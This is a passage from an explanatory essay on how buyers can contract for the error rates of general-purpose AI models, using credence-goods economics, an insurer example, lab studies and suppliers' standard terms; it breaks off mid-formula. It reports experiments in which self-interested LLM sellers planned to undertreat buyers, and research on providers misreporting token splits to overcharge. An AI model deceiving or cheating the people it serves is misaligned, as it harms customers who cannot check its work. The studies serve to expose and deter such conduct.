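# Contracting for the reliability of general-purpose AI models when errors are hard to verify

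## What an error-rate guarantee is, and why general-purpose models make it difficult

An error-rate guarantee is a contractual promise that at most a stated share of a service's outputs will be wrong, with a remedy for the buyer if more are. Such promises are familiar in outsourcing, where the provider takes responsibility for its staff's work through warranties and agreed service levels. They are rare for general-purpose AI models, which suppliers train without a particular job in mind and customers use for thousands of different tasks, such as drafting letters, writing code and summarising files. *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a market in which suppliers mostly promise that the service will be available and disclaim the accuracy of its outputs.

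Availability is easy to promise because both sides can log whether a server answered at a given time. It is harder to establish whether the answer was right, and how much harder depends on what the buyer asked for.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. The buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before paying, but has to try an experience good, such as wine, to judge it. Phillip Nelson proposed these two categories in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

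Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Some mean goods like car repairs, where the buyer can see how things turned out but cannot tell which repair the car needed. Others mean goods whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as organic food, where the shopper knows what they want but has no cheap way to find out whether they got it. Most AI output resembles the organic food. An insurance manager knows what a correct summary of a claim file looks like, but checking a particular summary means paying somebody to read the file, which is the expense the firm bought the summary to avoid. *The Economics of Credence Goods* models the car repair case, so its results need some care when applied to AI services.

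The same model can supply all three kinds of good. A picture for a slide is close to a search good, because the buyer can look at it and keep it or ask for another. Code that comes with a complete test suite is also easy to judge, since the buyer can run the tests with little effort before accepting it. But *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) notes that a program may fail only in edge cases, and a buyer whose tests miss those cases learns about them when a customer runs into one, if at all. A summary of a patient's medical record is the hardest of the three to judge. If the model leaves out an allergy, nothing in the summary looks wrong, and only someone who reads the record itself will find the omission.

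The evidence on whether buyers get better at spotting errors with practice is discouraging. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 participants an estimation task and advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. When the researchers explained how the algorithm worked, participants got better at recognising its bias but made worse decisions. Decisions improved when the researchers revealed the correct answer after every round, but a buyer of summaries does not have correct answers to learn from. Explanations also did harm in a more practical setting. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check data that an AI tool had extracted from documents, and those who saw a model's explanation of its answer worked fast but were less likely to detect errors.

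Left to themselves, people check a model's answers unevenly. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of the selective checkers look only at answers that strike them as odd, so they miss plausible errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) found that some Reddit users with legal problems acted on AI advice because it was reassuring and read like a lawyer's.

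### What it costs to look

Suppose an insurer buys 100,000 claim-file summaries a month at $0.50 each, for a monthly total of $50,000. The supplier has promised to use a model that costs the supplier $0.30 per summary and makes errors in 2% of summaries. It also has a model that costs $0.10 per summary and makes errors in 5%. An expert charges $10 to compare a summary with its file. An undetected error costs the insurer $40 on average. Most do no harm, but a few lead a claims handler to pay or refuse the wrong sum.

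| | Promised model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cost per summary | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| Share of summaries with an error | 2% | 5% |
| Supplier's monthly margin | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Wrong summaries per month | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Insurer's monthly loss from undetected errors | $80,000 | $200,000 |

If the supplier quietly serves the cheaper model, it gains $20,000 a month and the insurer loses $120,000. Both models write fluent summaries, and the cheaper one may well be faster.

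The figures are illustrative, but the error rates are plausible. In late 2025, Vectara, which sells software for detecting unsupported statements in AI output, tested models by having them summarise about 7,700 articles. The best model had errors in 3.3% of its summaries, and several well-known models had errors in more than 10%.

Checking every summary would cost the insurer too much. A hundred thousand checks at $10 each come to $1 million a month, which is twenty times the fees and five times the loss from the worse model. Checking only when the stakes seem to justify it doesn't help either if the insurer cannot tell one summary from another. A check is worth its cost only if the chance of an error times $40 exceeds $10, which means more than one summary in four must be wrong. At error rates of 2% or 5%, checking any individual summary costs more than it is expected to save. Any guarantee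 must therefore rest on samples or on evidence other than full checking.

Checking a sample costs much less. Four hundred summaries drawn at random cost $4,000 to check and contain on average 8 errors if the supplier runs the promised model, or 20 if it runs the cheaper one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, illustrate the other kind of evidence with the everyday advice to ask your mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something. Similarly, a trustworthy record of which model produced each summary would reveal a switch to the cheaper model without the insurer having to read any files, but it would not show whether the promised model errs in 2% of cases or in 4%.

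### Noticing an error and proving one

Suppose the insurer's claims handlers complain in March that the summaries have got worse. Even if they are right and the supplier knows it, the insurer cannot enforce a promise unless it can prove the decline to a judge or arbitrator, who has to decide from the evidence the parties present. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in passing that a customer may observe that the problem with a car persists and yet be unable to verify it, and that any model of such a market has to specify what the parties can prove to a court. Contract theorists usually call a fact "verifiable" when a court can establish it, but the word has a narrower meaning in the study of credence goods, so "provable in court" is the safer term.

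In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, gives an example close to the insurer's situation. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are many possible impurities, and the parties find it hard to specify in advance what "pure" means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. Both parties can see the ash, but the mine may still be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal because the contract doesn't mention ash, so the plant can only renegotiate from a weak position.

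"Accurate summaries" is as vague a term as "pure coal". To turn the handlers' complaint into a claim, the insurer would need the files, the summaries exactly as the supplier delivered them, a definition of error that both sides had agreed beforehand, and some assurance that nobody had hand-picked the bad cases. Running a file through the model again would not replace a missing record. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate part of reliability because an AI agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the identical task on the next. If a supplier reruns a disputed file in front of an arbitrator and gets a faultless summary, that is very weak evidence of what the model produced in March.

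The supplier also has a better reply available, which is that the files changed.

### One model, many error rates

A model's error rate depends on the task population, meaning the set of real inputs over which errors are counted, although people speak of it as a fixed property of the model. The rate changes with that population, much as a car's fuel consumption changes with the road.

*HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that scores a model's answers against a reference world whose true state the testers control. On its computer-terminal tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an overall error rate of 5.9%, but the rate was 0.9% for questions about causes and 23.1% for questions involving uncertainty. The overall rate gives the five question types equal weight, and a real buyer's questions won't be evenly split among them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of academic references that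 models invented also varied by subject, from 26.6% in AI and language processing to 50.1% in structural engineering.

For a buyer with several types of input, the overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …

where each w is the share of inputs of one type and each e is the model's error rate on that type. Let the promised model err in 1% of short claim files and 6% of long ones. If 80% of the insurer's files are short, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, as promised. Now a bad winter brings in complicated injury claims and the proportions reverse. The rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%. The supplier has changed nothing, and the insurer sees the very figure that a switch to the cheaper model would have produced in an ordinary month. The assumption behind the sum is realistic, since Vectara found more errors in summaries of long and complex articles than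 in summaries of short and simple ones.

The prompt, meaning the instructions that go in with the file, also affects the error rate, and in most contracts the buyer writes it. In the study of invented references, the framing of the request mattered, though less than the subject did. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, framing scored 0.115 and subject 0.193. The error rate also depends on whether the model can search the insurer's policy documents or must answer from memory, and on how much room it has to work through a problem. In *HalluWorld*'s terminal tasks, models that reason at length before answering had error rates of 5.9% to 21.0%, compared with 26.3% to 56.5% for standard models. Part of that gap came from the test, which allowed the reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of output and the standard ones 256.

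Even with all of this fixed, the error rate depends on the denominator. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models named nonexistent software packages when asked for code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the requests and a refusal contains no invented package. Excluding refusals, its rate per response is about 3.1%. A supplier could quote any of these numbers in good faith. The choice of measure can also determine which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the largest share of correct answers, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

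An error rate also depends on the model version, which suppliers replace every few months. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found that by 5:20 that afternoon the same web page gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. Even if that is right, a contract that tied the promised rate to "the supplier's published figure" would have allowed about twice as many errors from the new model before the change as after it.

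### What a guarantee needs

A promised error rate of 2% for the insurer's summaries therefore means almost nothing by itself. A guarantee also needs a definition of an error, a way to measure the rate, a remedy if the rate is exceeded, and someone to decide disputes.

The definition has to specify what makes a summary wrong, such as whether any missing date is an error or only one that would change the payment. It also has to fix the task population and the setting, so that seasonal changes in difficulty neither count as a breach nor hide one. The measurement has to come from a sample that neither side could influence, with a grader whose own mistakes are few enough, or well enough known, to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5% one.

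The remedy has to be large enough to matter to the supplier, and the natural one, refunding the $0.50 fee for each wrong summary, is too small. Even if every wrong summary is found, using the cheaper model saves the supplier $20,000 a month and adds only 3,000 refunds, which cost it $1,500.

In a dispute, the insurer has a reason to call every borderline summary wrong, and the supplier has a reason to call it fine. The final decision must therefore be made by someone who gains from neither answer, and that person must be allowed to see the claim files, which contain people's medical histories.

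## How markets work when buyers cannot judge the service

A supplier that secretly serves a cheaper AI model cheats buyers the way a dishonest mechanic does, because they cannot easily tell what they received. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out the standard economic model of markets for such services, called credence goods, in 2006. In that model, it is enough to keep a selfish seller honest either to make the seller responsible for solving the buyer's problem or to let the buyer see which service the seller provided. In laboratory experiments, making sellers responsible worked very well, but letting buyers see the service hardly worked at all.

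This finding favours contracts that promise a result over contracts that only disclose how the supplier did the work. It needs adapting for AI, though, because a mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, while an AI supplier often doesn't know which of its model's outputs are wrong.

### Three ways to cheat

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use the example of a car with a leaking radiator. The car may need a new gasket or a whole new radiator, and the mechanic can tell which but the owner can't. Fitting a gasket when the car needs a radiator is undertreatment, fitting a radiator when a gasket would be enough is overtreatment, and fitting a gasket but billing for a radiator is overcharging. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour. Overcharging only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, although fear of it may keep owners away.

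Dulleck and colleagues assigned numbers to the model for their 2011 experiment. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. A gasket costs the mechanic 2 and a radiator costs 6, and half of all cars need the radiator. The mechanic posts a price for each job, and an owner who comes in must accept whatever the mechanic decides. Either side can refuse to deal and keep 1.6.

With no rules, a selfish mechanic fits a gasket every time and bills for a radiator. This fixes the car only half the time, so the repair is worth 5 on average to the owner, who will pay at most 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so the highest acceptable price is 3. At that price the mechanic makes 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying closed. Nobody trades, even though honest repairs would be worth 10 and cost 4 on average.

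Liability, in this literature, means that the mechanic must fix the car, which rules out undertreatment by definition. The mechanic still bills every job as a radiator replacement because the owner cannot see which part was fitted, so the owner in effect faces a single price. That single price also removes the reason to overtreat, because fitting a radiator where a gasket would do costs the mechanic an extra 4 and brings in no extra revenue. Every car gets the repair it needs, the owner pays 8 and keeps 2, and the mechanic earns 8 minus an average cost of 4.

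Under verifiability, the mechanic does not have to fix the car but can bill only for the part actually installed. This makes overcharging impossible, and the mechanic's choice of repair depends on which one has the larger mark-up.

| Gasket price | Radiator price | Mark-ups | What a selfish mechanic fits | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 and 2 | always a gasket | 5 − 6 = −1 |
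| 4 | 10 | 2 and 4 | always a radiator | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 and 4 | the part the car needs | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Of these three price lists, only the one with equal mark-ups gives the owner more than 1.6. A mechanic who always fitted gaskets, or always fitted radiators, could also attract owners with a low enough price, but would then earn at most 1 or 2 per car instead of 4. So it is in the mechanic's own interest to post equal mark-ups. The argument's weak point is that a mechanic who earns 4 either way has no reason to prefer the right part to the wrong one, and the theory simply assumes that an indifferent mechanic is honest.

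At $0.50 a summary, the insurer's supplier makes $0.20 with the promised AI model and $0.40 with the cheaper one, so it earns more by undertreating. To equalise the mark-ups, the contract would have to set a price of $0.30 for summaries from the cheaper model and require a trustworthy record of which model wrote each summary.

### What happened in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for money, in groups of four sellers and four buyers, for 16 rounds. They tested 16 versions of the game, covering every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with) and competition (buyers could choose among the four sellers). The results without reputation or competition were as follows.

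| | No rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade realised | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | impossible | 60% | impossible |
| Overcharging for minor problems | 88% | 75% | impossible | impossible |
| Average price paid | 7.08 | 7.77 | 6.44 | 7.46 |
| Buyer's average profit per round | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

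The theory predicted no trade without a rule and full efficiency in the other three columns. Its predictions for liability were roughly right. The market did better than predicted without any rule, partly because some sellers were honest throughout, and much worse than predicted with verifiability alone. In both cases, buyers earned an average of about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by never trading.

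Verifiability failed partly because sellers posted equal mark-ups in only about 4% of cases. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which look fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each make 3 on average, but the seller earns more by undertreating. Even sellers who did post equal mark-ups gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to sellers' dislike of earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller makes 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one, so the seller can equalise their earnings by overtreating without losing money.

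Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also report an explanation that applies to AI companies, which are unlikely to run up a customer's bill out of envy. A theoretical paper by Hilger shows that the equal mark-up solution fails when buyers don't know sellers' costs, because a seller with one set of costs can gain by copying the prices of a seller with another. The insurer doesn't know what a summary costs its supplier to produce, so it cannot tell whether two prices carry the same mark-up.

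These results led Dulleck and colleagues to withdraw the advice about asking the mechanic for the old part, which two of them had endorsed in 2006. A record of which AI model wrote each summary is more useful than the old part if the contract names the model, because the insurer has already decided which model it wants and only needs to know that it got it. If the supplier can choose a model for each file, the record is no more useful than the old part, because it shows which model the supplier chose but not whether the file needed a better one.

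The success of liability also needs qualification. The experimenters enforced it by removing the option to undertreat, so buyers never had to prove a claim that a seller disputed. Buyers also paid more under liability. When Dulleck and colleagues combined liability with competition, prices fell so far that the average seller would have done better to stay out of the market. Suppliers competing on price might therefore offer guarantees they cannot afford to honour.

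### Reputation, competition and second opinions

In the 2011 experiment, market pressure was mostly a poor substitute for liability, which matters to buyers when liability is hard to enforce. Without liability or verifiability, letting buyers recognise sellers raised the share who traded from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before (56% of major problems, compared with 53%). Competition raised trade to 73% and cut prices by about two units, while undertreatment rose to 73%, though that rise was not statistically significant. Verifiability helped somewhat once buyers could choose among sellers, with 34% of the possible gains realised instead of 13%, but liability with competition achieved 92%.

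Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether repeat business and competition protect customers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a study in which Henry Schneider took a car to garages undercover, sometimes saying he was new in town and wanted a regular mechanic, and sometimes that he was about to move away. The prospect of repeat business made no detectable difference to the repairs, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee, which customers can easily see, by about 37%. German garages with more rivals nearby were less likely to cheat, but in Switzerland the density of dentists had no effect on how often they recommended unnecessary treatment. In one laboratory study, sellers undertreated and overcharged more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed, apparently because low prices make a good reputation less valuable.

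Reputation should be even weaker for AI summaries. Buyers in the 2011 experiment saw their payoff after each round, so they knew when a treatment had failed. After a failure, only 32% traded in the next round, compared with 57% of those whose problem the seller had solved. An insurer that receives a fluent but wrong summary does not find out that it is wrong, so it will probably keep buying.

In a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, discussed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, buyers don't need second opinions if every expert diagnoses carefully, but experts can stop being careful once buyers stop asking for them. Some checking therefore has to continue even when it keeps finding nothing, so an insurer would have to keep sampling summaries after a few good months. In the laboratory, second opinions reduced overtreatment but raised efficiency only when they were cheap to get. In a Swiss field experiment,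 a patient told dentists that he had posted his X-ray on a website where other dentists gave free advice. The share recommending unnecessary treatment went from 29% to 27%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second AI model can provide another opinion very cheaply, but that opinion is of little use if both models make the same mistakes.

### The three frauds in AI services

A supplier that serves a cheaper AI model at the full price combines two of the mechanic's tricks. It overcharges for every summary, because it bills for a model it did not run, and it undertreats the files that needed the better model. A supplier that openly routes some files to a smaller model and bills them at a lower rate does not overcharge, but it may still undertreat. A supplier overtreats when it runs and bills for needless computation, such as a long chain of reasoning on a question that needed none.

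Which of these a buyer should worry about depends on how it pays. The insurer pays a fixed price per summary, so its supplier profits from using less computation. Many AI services instead charge by the token, which gives them a reason to use or report too many tokens. The theory suggests that a supplier wanting to inflate its bill would rather invent tokens than compute them, since both bring in the same revenue but invented tokens cost nothing to produce. The customer cannot tell the difference when the model's reasoning is hidden. Sun and colleagues have developed a way to audit whether providers pad the hidden reasoning with extra tokens.

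*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider can overcharge even for text the customer can see, because the same words can be split into tokens in more than one way. If an AI model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same text.

One safeguard is to make the provider publish the probabilities from which the model drew each token, so that customers can challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues tested whether a provider could overcharge despite this safeguard. They used responses to 600 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, generated by several small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families. Their algorithm repeatedly splits a token, usually a long one, in two, and then checks whether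 the model could have produced the resulting sequence. If so, it reports that sequence; otherwise, it reports the one the model actually generated.

The check relies on a common setting called top-p sampling, which limits each token to the smallest set of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. A reported token from outside that set would expose the fraud. For one Llama model, the algorithm could inflate the token count by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the check. These figures come from a setting that makes outputs unusually varied, as people might want for creative writing, and the method works less well at other settings. Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, but a cheat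 can make money without finding it.

A provider that publishes no probabilities can overstate its token count more freely, and could even report one token per character. The experiment shows that such fraud would be profitable, but it does not show that any provider commits it.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They prove that any scheme that adds up a price for each token and gives the provider no reason to misreport must work this way. A provider can keep its average margin by setting its price per character to its price per token times the average number of tokens per character. The customer can then check the bill by counting characters. This does not help with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot see the characters, or with errors, because a wrong summary can be as long as a right one.

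### Language models as sellers and buyers

Two recent studies put language models into the credence goods game. In the simpler part of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played all the roles. Four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers in a single round, with nearly the same payoffs as in the 2011 study, and Erlei simulated 40 markets for each version. Every AI buyer approached a seller when there was liability, but none did without it, even when verifiability applied. The buyers' caution was mostly justified. AI sellers told to maximise their own payoff planned to cheat whenever they could, and sellers given no objective mostly did the same. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff generally chose the right treatment.

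Erlei also recruited about 300 people as buyers and 300 as sellers, and then had further groups of human buyers face AI sellers. With no rule in force, 66% of buyers approached a human seller but only 44% to 50% approached an AI one. Liability removed the gap, raising the share to 77% or 78% for both. It also removed the gap in income. Without a rule, groups with human sellers earned 61% of the maximum possible income and groups with AI sellers earned about 38%, while under liability both earned about 84%. These percentages count what people earn by not trading, so they are not comparable with the table above. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the human sellers were ordinary people while the AI model was instructed to care only about money.

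In another version, human sellers could delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Even without any other rule, 80% of buyers bought when they could see the objective, compared with 66% when they could not, and income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. Disclosing the AI's objective might therefore be an alternative to liability if buyers can trust the disclosure. The experimenter ensured that buyers saw the objective actually used in the prompt, but a supplier's statement about its own priorities carries no such assurance. Erlei suggests that some regulation may be necessary before disclosure is more than cheap talk.

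Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the all-AI version with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For each combination of rule and seller's objective, they ran 50 one-round markets (600 in total) and 15 markets of 16 rounds. The AI buyers chose by price and ignored mark-ups. In the one-round markets with verifiability, sellers with no stated objective charged 4 and 7 on average. Those prices reward undertreatment and leave the buyer with an expected gain of 1, yet every buyer bought. Selfish sellers charged 5 and 9, prices with equal mark-ups that would give the buyer an expected gain of 3 if the seller were honest, but no buyer bought. These sellers were in fact planning to cheat as well.

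Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers entered the market, but selfish sellers kept planning to undertreat almost everyone. Erlei and Meub compared these markets with the human ones from 2011. In the competitive markets without reputation, verifiability raised the share of possible gains realised from 13% to 34% among people, but cut it from 47% to 9% among AI agents with no stated objective.

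These simulations are useful for understanding AI agents that buy on a company's behalf. An agent that compares prices but overlooks incentives will pick the supplier with the strongest reason to cut corners. The simulations are much weaker evidence about how AI companies behave, because a company has customers to lose and employees who may reveal misconduct, and it does not take its aims from a one-line prompt. The results also depend on the AI model. Under verifiability, the Claude buyers never entered the market, while the GPT-5.1 buyers entered for two of the four types of seller. Running one model 50 times with the same instructions is also closer to asking one person 50 times than to asking 50 people. The experiments with human buyers are better evidence because those buyers had their own money at stake. Their results agree with the 2011 results on the main point, that liability matters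 most.

### When the seller does not know the diagnosis

In all these games, the seller learns exactly what each buyer needs before deciding what to provide. The insurer's supplier knows which AI model it ran and how much computation it used, but it usually does not know that one summary among 100,000 gives the wrong accident date, so a contract cannot induce it to reveal the error. Finding the error would cost the supplier as much as it would cost the insurer.

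A failure is also weaker evidence against an AI supplier than against the mechanic in the repair game. There the expensive treatment always works, so one failure proves that the mechanic undertreated the car. The promised AI model gets 2% of summaries wrong even when the supplier keeps its promise, and the cheaper model gets 5% wrong. If the insurer initially considers the two models equally likely, an error in one randomly chosen summary raises the probability of the cheaper model only to 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%. Medicine is a closer comparison than car repair because, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out, treatments sometimes fail by chance, so a patient who stays ill has not necessarily had the wrong one.

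In a few studies, sellers can make honest mistakes. In an experiment by Balafoutas and others, summarised by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, sellers received an imperfect diagnosis and could pay to improve it. The uncertainty increased wrong treatment and kept some buyers away, and efficiency fell by about 16%. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) studies sellers who always recognise a severe problem but sometimes mistake a mild one for severe. If a third of problems are severe and sellers misjudge a fifth of the mild ones, a diagnosis of "severe" is right only 71% of the time. In the paper's experiment, about 60% of sellers exaggerated problems they had diagnosed as mild, and even a buyer who learned that the problem was mild could not have known whether the seller had lied or made a mistake. The evidence is mixed, since the paper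 also cites an experiment by Schniter and others in which diagnostic error did not make sellers more dishonest.

An AI supplier could disguise lower quality as honest error in the same way. If it switches to the cheaper model, each additional mistake looks just like the mistakes the better model would have made anyway, so only the number of mistakes reveals the switch.

Liability can still work if it applies to that number. Suppose the supplier had to pay the insurer $40, its full loss, for every wrong summary. With the promised model, each summary would cost the supplier $0.30 to produce and an average of 2% × $40 = $0.80 in compensation, or $1.10 in total. With the cheaper model, it would cost $0.10 plus 5% × $40 = $2.00, or $2.10 in total. The supplier would choose the promised model out of self-interest, without knowing which summaries were wrong. However, it would lose money at $0.50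 a summary, so the price would have to rise above $1.10. Buyers in the laboratory also paid higher prices under liability. The insurer would be no worse off at a price of up to $1.30, because it already pays $0.50 and bears $0.80 in losses.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a later model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer in which it is costly to diagnose what the buyer needs, and the buyer cannot see whether the seller has done so. The seller can diagnose each case, give everyone the cheap treatment or give everyone the expensive one. An AI supplier has the same options when it decides whether to use computation to assess how hard a file is before choosing a model for it. In the theory, a large enough warranty payment for failures stops the seller from giving everyone the cheap treatment, but not from giving everyone the expensive one, which never fails. To prevent that, the mark-up on the cheap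 treatment has to be high enough to cover the cost of diagnosis.

Both the warranty and the $40 compensation depend on someone detecting the failures. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer warn that liability may work better in theory than in practice, because failures can be hard to prove and can result from things the seller is not responsible for, including the buyer's own conduct. They also discuss a model by Bester and Dahm in which the payment depends on the buyer's report of whether the treatment worked, so the buyer also needs a reason to tell the truth.

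A car owner detects many failures just by driving the car, but the insurer has to pay for its checks, so it checks only a sample of summaries. If the supplier owes money only for the errors the insurer finds, it has almost no incentive to keep using the more accurate model. In a monthly sample of 400 summaries, the cheaper model would add about 12 errors. Switching to it would cost the supplier 12 × $40 = $480 more in compensation but save it $20,000. For liability to deter the switch, the payment must depend on the error rate that the sample implies for all 100,000 summaries.

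## What software and model suppliers promise now

The large AI suppliers' standard contracts give the insurer no claim to any payment that depends on the error rate. They follow a pattern that business software companies settled on long before language models. The seller promises at most that the product will match its documentation, and otherwise supplies it "as is". It refuses to pay for knock-on losses, caps its remaining liability at about a year's fees, and gives credits when the service goes down. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), an archive of online terms, lists a refusal to warrant quality for 292 of 352 platforms, including Netflix.

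The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, and the customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about how well the service works | None | It will match its documentation | None, apart from uptime |
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None | None |
| Who must check outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer |
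| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, except for wilful misconduct and a few other cases | Excluded |
| Most the supplier can owe | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for wilful misconduct and gross negligence | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |
| Cap on cover for intellectual property claims | None | None | None |

OpenAI has since issued a version of its business terms effective 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI still excludes indirect losses, caps liability at twelve months' payments, and does not warrant that content will be accurate. The documentation warranty and the exception for wilful misconduct come from the May 2025 text. Large buyers can negotiate other terms, but they rarely publish them.

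### A wrong summary under the standard terms

Even if the insurer could prove that 5% of last month's summaries contained errors, it would have no grounds for complaint under Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic never promised a lower error rate. Anthropic expressly disclaims any warranty that its outputs are accurate, complete or error-free. It warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules.

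The customer also acknowledges that nobody should rely on factual statements in the outputs without checking them independently, and must pass this warning on to its users. OpenAI makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy, and AWS makes it responsible for every decision based on the output. The insurer cannot afford to check every summary, so the supplier can argue in its defence that the loss came from a claims handler who relied on an unchecked one.

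Before a US health insurer sends patients' medical data to OpenAI, it must also sign OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*. In it, the customer accepts that outputs do not replace trained staff, including "claims personnel", regardless of any warranties in the main agreement.

Figures quoted during the sale don't help the buyer either. The agreement with AWS replaces everything the two sides said beforehand, and answers in a buyer's tender questionnaire have no contractual force. If AWS wrote "2% errors" in such a questionnaire and the rate reached 5%, it would owe nothing under the contract, assuming a court enforced the clause.

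### Could a benchmark score count as documentation?

OpenAI's promise that its services will match their documentation looks more useful. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI defines documentation as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". Suppose a launch page gives a model's hallucination rate as 4% and the insurer later finds errors in 10% of the model's summaries. The insurer could argue that the page is public, describes how the model performs and was the insurer's reason for buying the service. It could add that OpenAI's supply of the service "as is" is subject to this warranty.

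OpenAI has good counterarguments. Its definition of "Services" lists "documentation" and "websites" separately, which suggests that not every web page is documentation. It also refuses, in the next clause, to warrant that outputs will be accurate. But the insurer's main difficulty is that a 4% error rate describes the model's answers to the questions in one test. The service still matches that description if the model makes errors in 4% of those answers and in 10% of the insurer's long injury files.

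A published score is therefore unlikely to guarantee an error rate on the buyer's own task, but it might help show that the supplier has substituted another model. If the insurer reran the same test under the same conditions and the error rate had risen from 4% to 9%, it could argue that the service no longer matched its description. The insurer would be in a stronger position if the documentation said that a request naming a particular model goes to that model, since secretly serving another one would then breach the warranty whatever the error rate.

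OpenAI changed the hallucination rates on its GPT-6 Astra launch page within a day, so buyers who want to rely on a published figure should keep a dated copy. A promised rate is safer in the order form that both sides sign. Under the May 2025 agreement, that form takes precedence over the standard terms, and later changes to those terms do not affect it unless the law requires the changes. A purchase order that the customer sends on its own has no effect.

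### Which losses count, and how much of them

Suppose the supplier promised the insurer an error rate of 2% in the contract, and the insurer can prove that the rate rose to 5%. The insurer's extra loss is $120,000 a month, mostly from claims that handlers wrongly paid or refused. The supplier will call this an indirect loss because it followed from the handlers' decisions, while the insurer will call it the natural result of a wrong summary.

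If the supplier wins that argument, the insurer may recover only the difference in value between the summaries it paid for and the ones it got. In the earlier example with equal mark-ups, where the worse summaries are priced at $0.30 instead of $0.50, that difference would be $20,000 a month, a sixth of the real loss. Anthropic also excludes "anticipated savings" and the cost of buying a substitute, so an insurer that bought summaries to save staff time could not recover the savings it missed or the cost of hiring people to do the work.

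If the whole $120,000 counts, the cap becomes the limit. The insurer pays 12 × $50,000 = $600,000 a year, so its losses use up the cap in five months. A full year of bad summaries would cost it $1.44 million, of which it could recover at most 42%. In general,

months until the cap is used up = 12p / (Δe × L)

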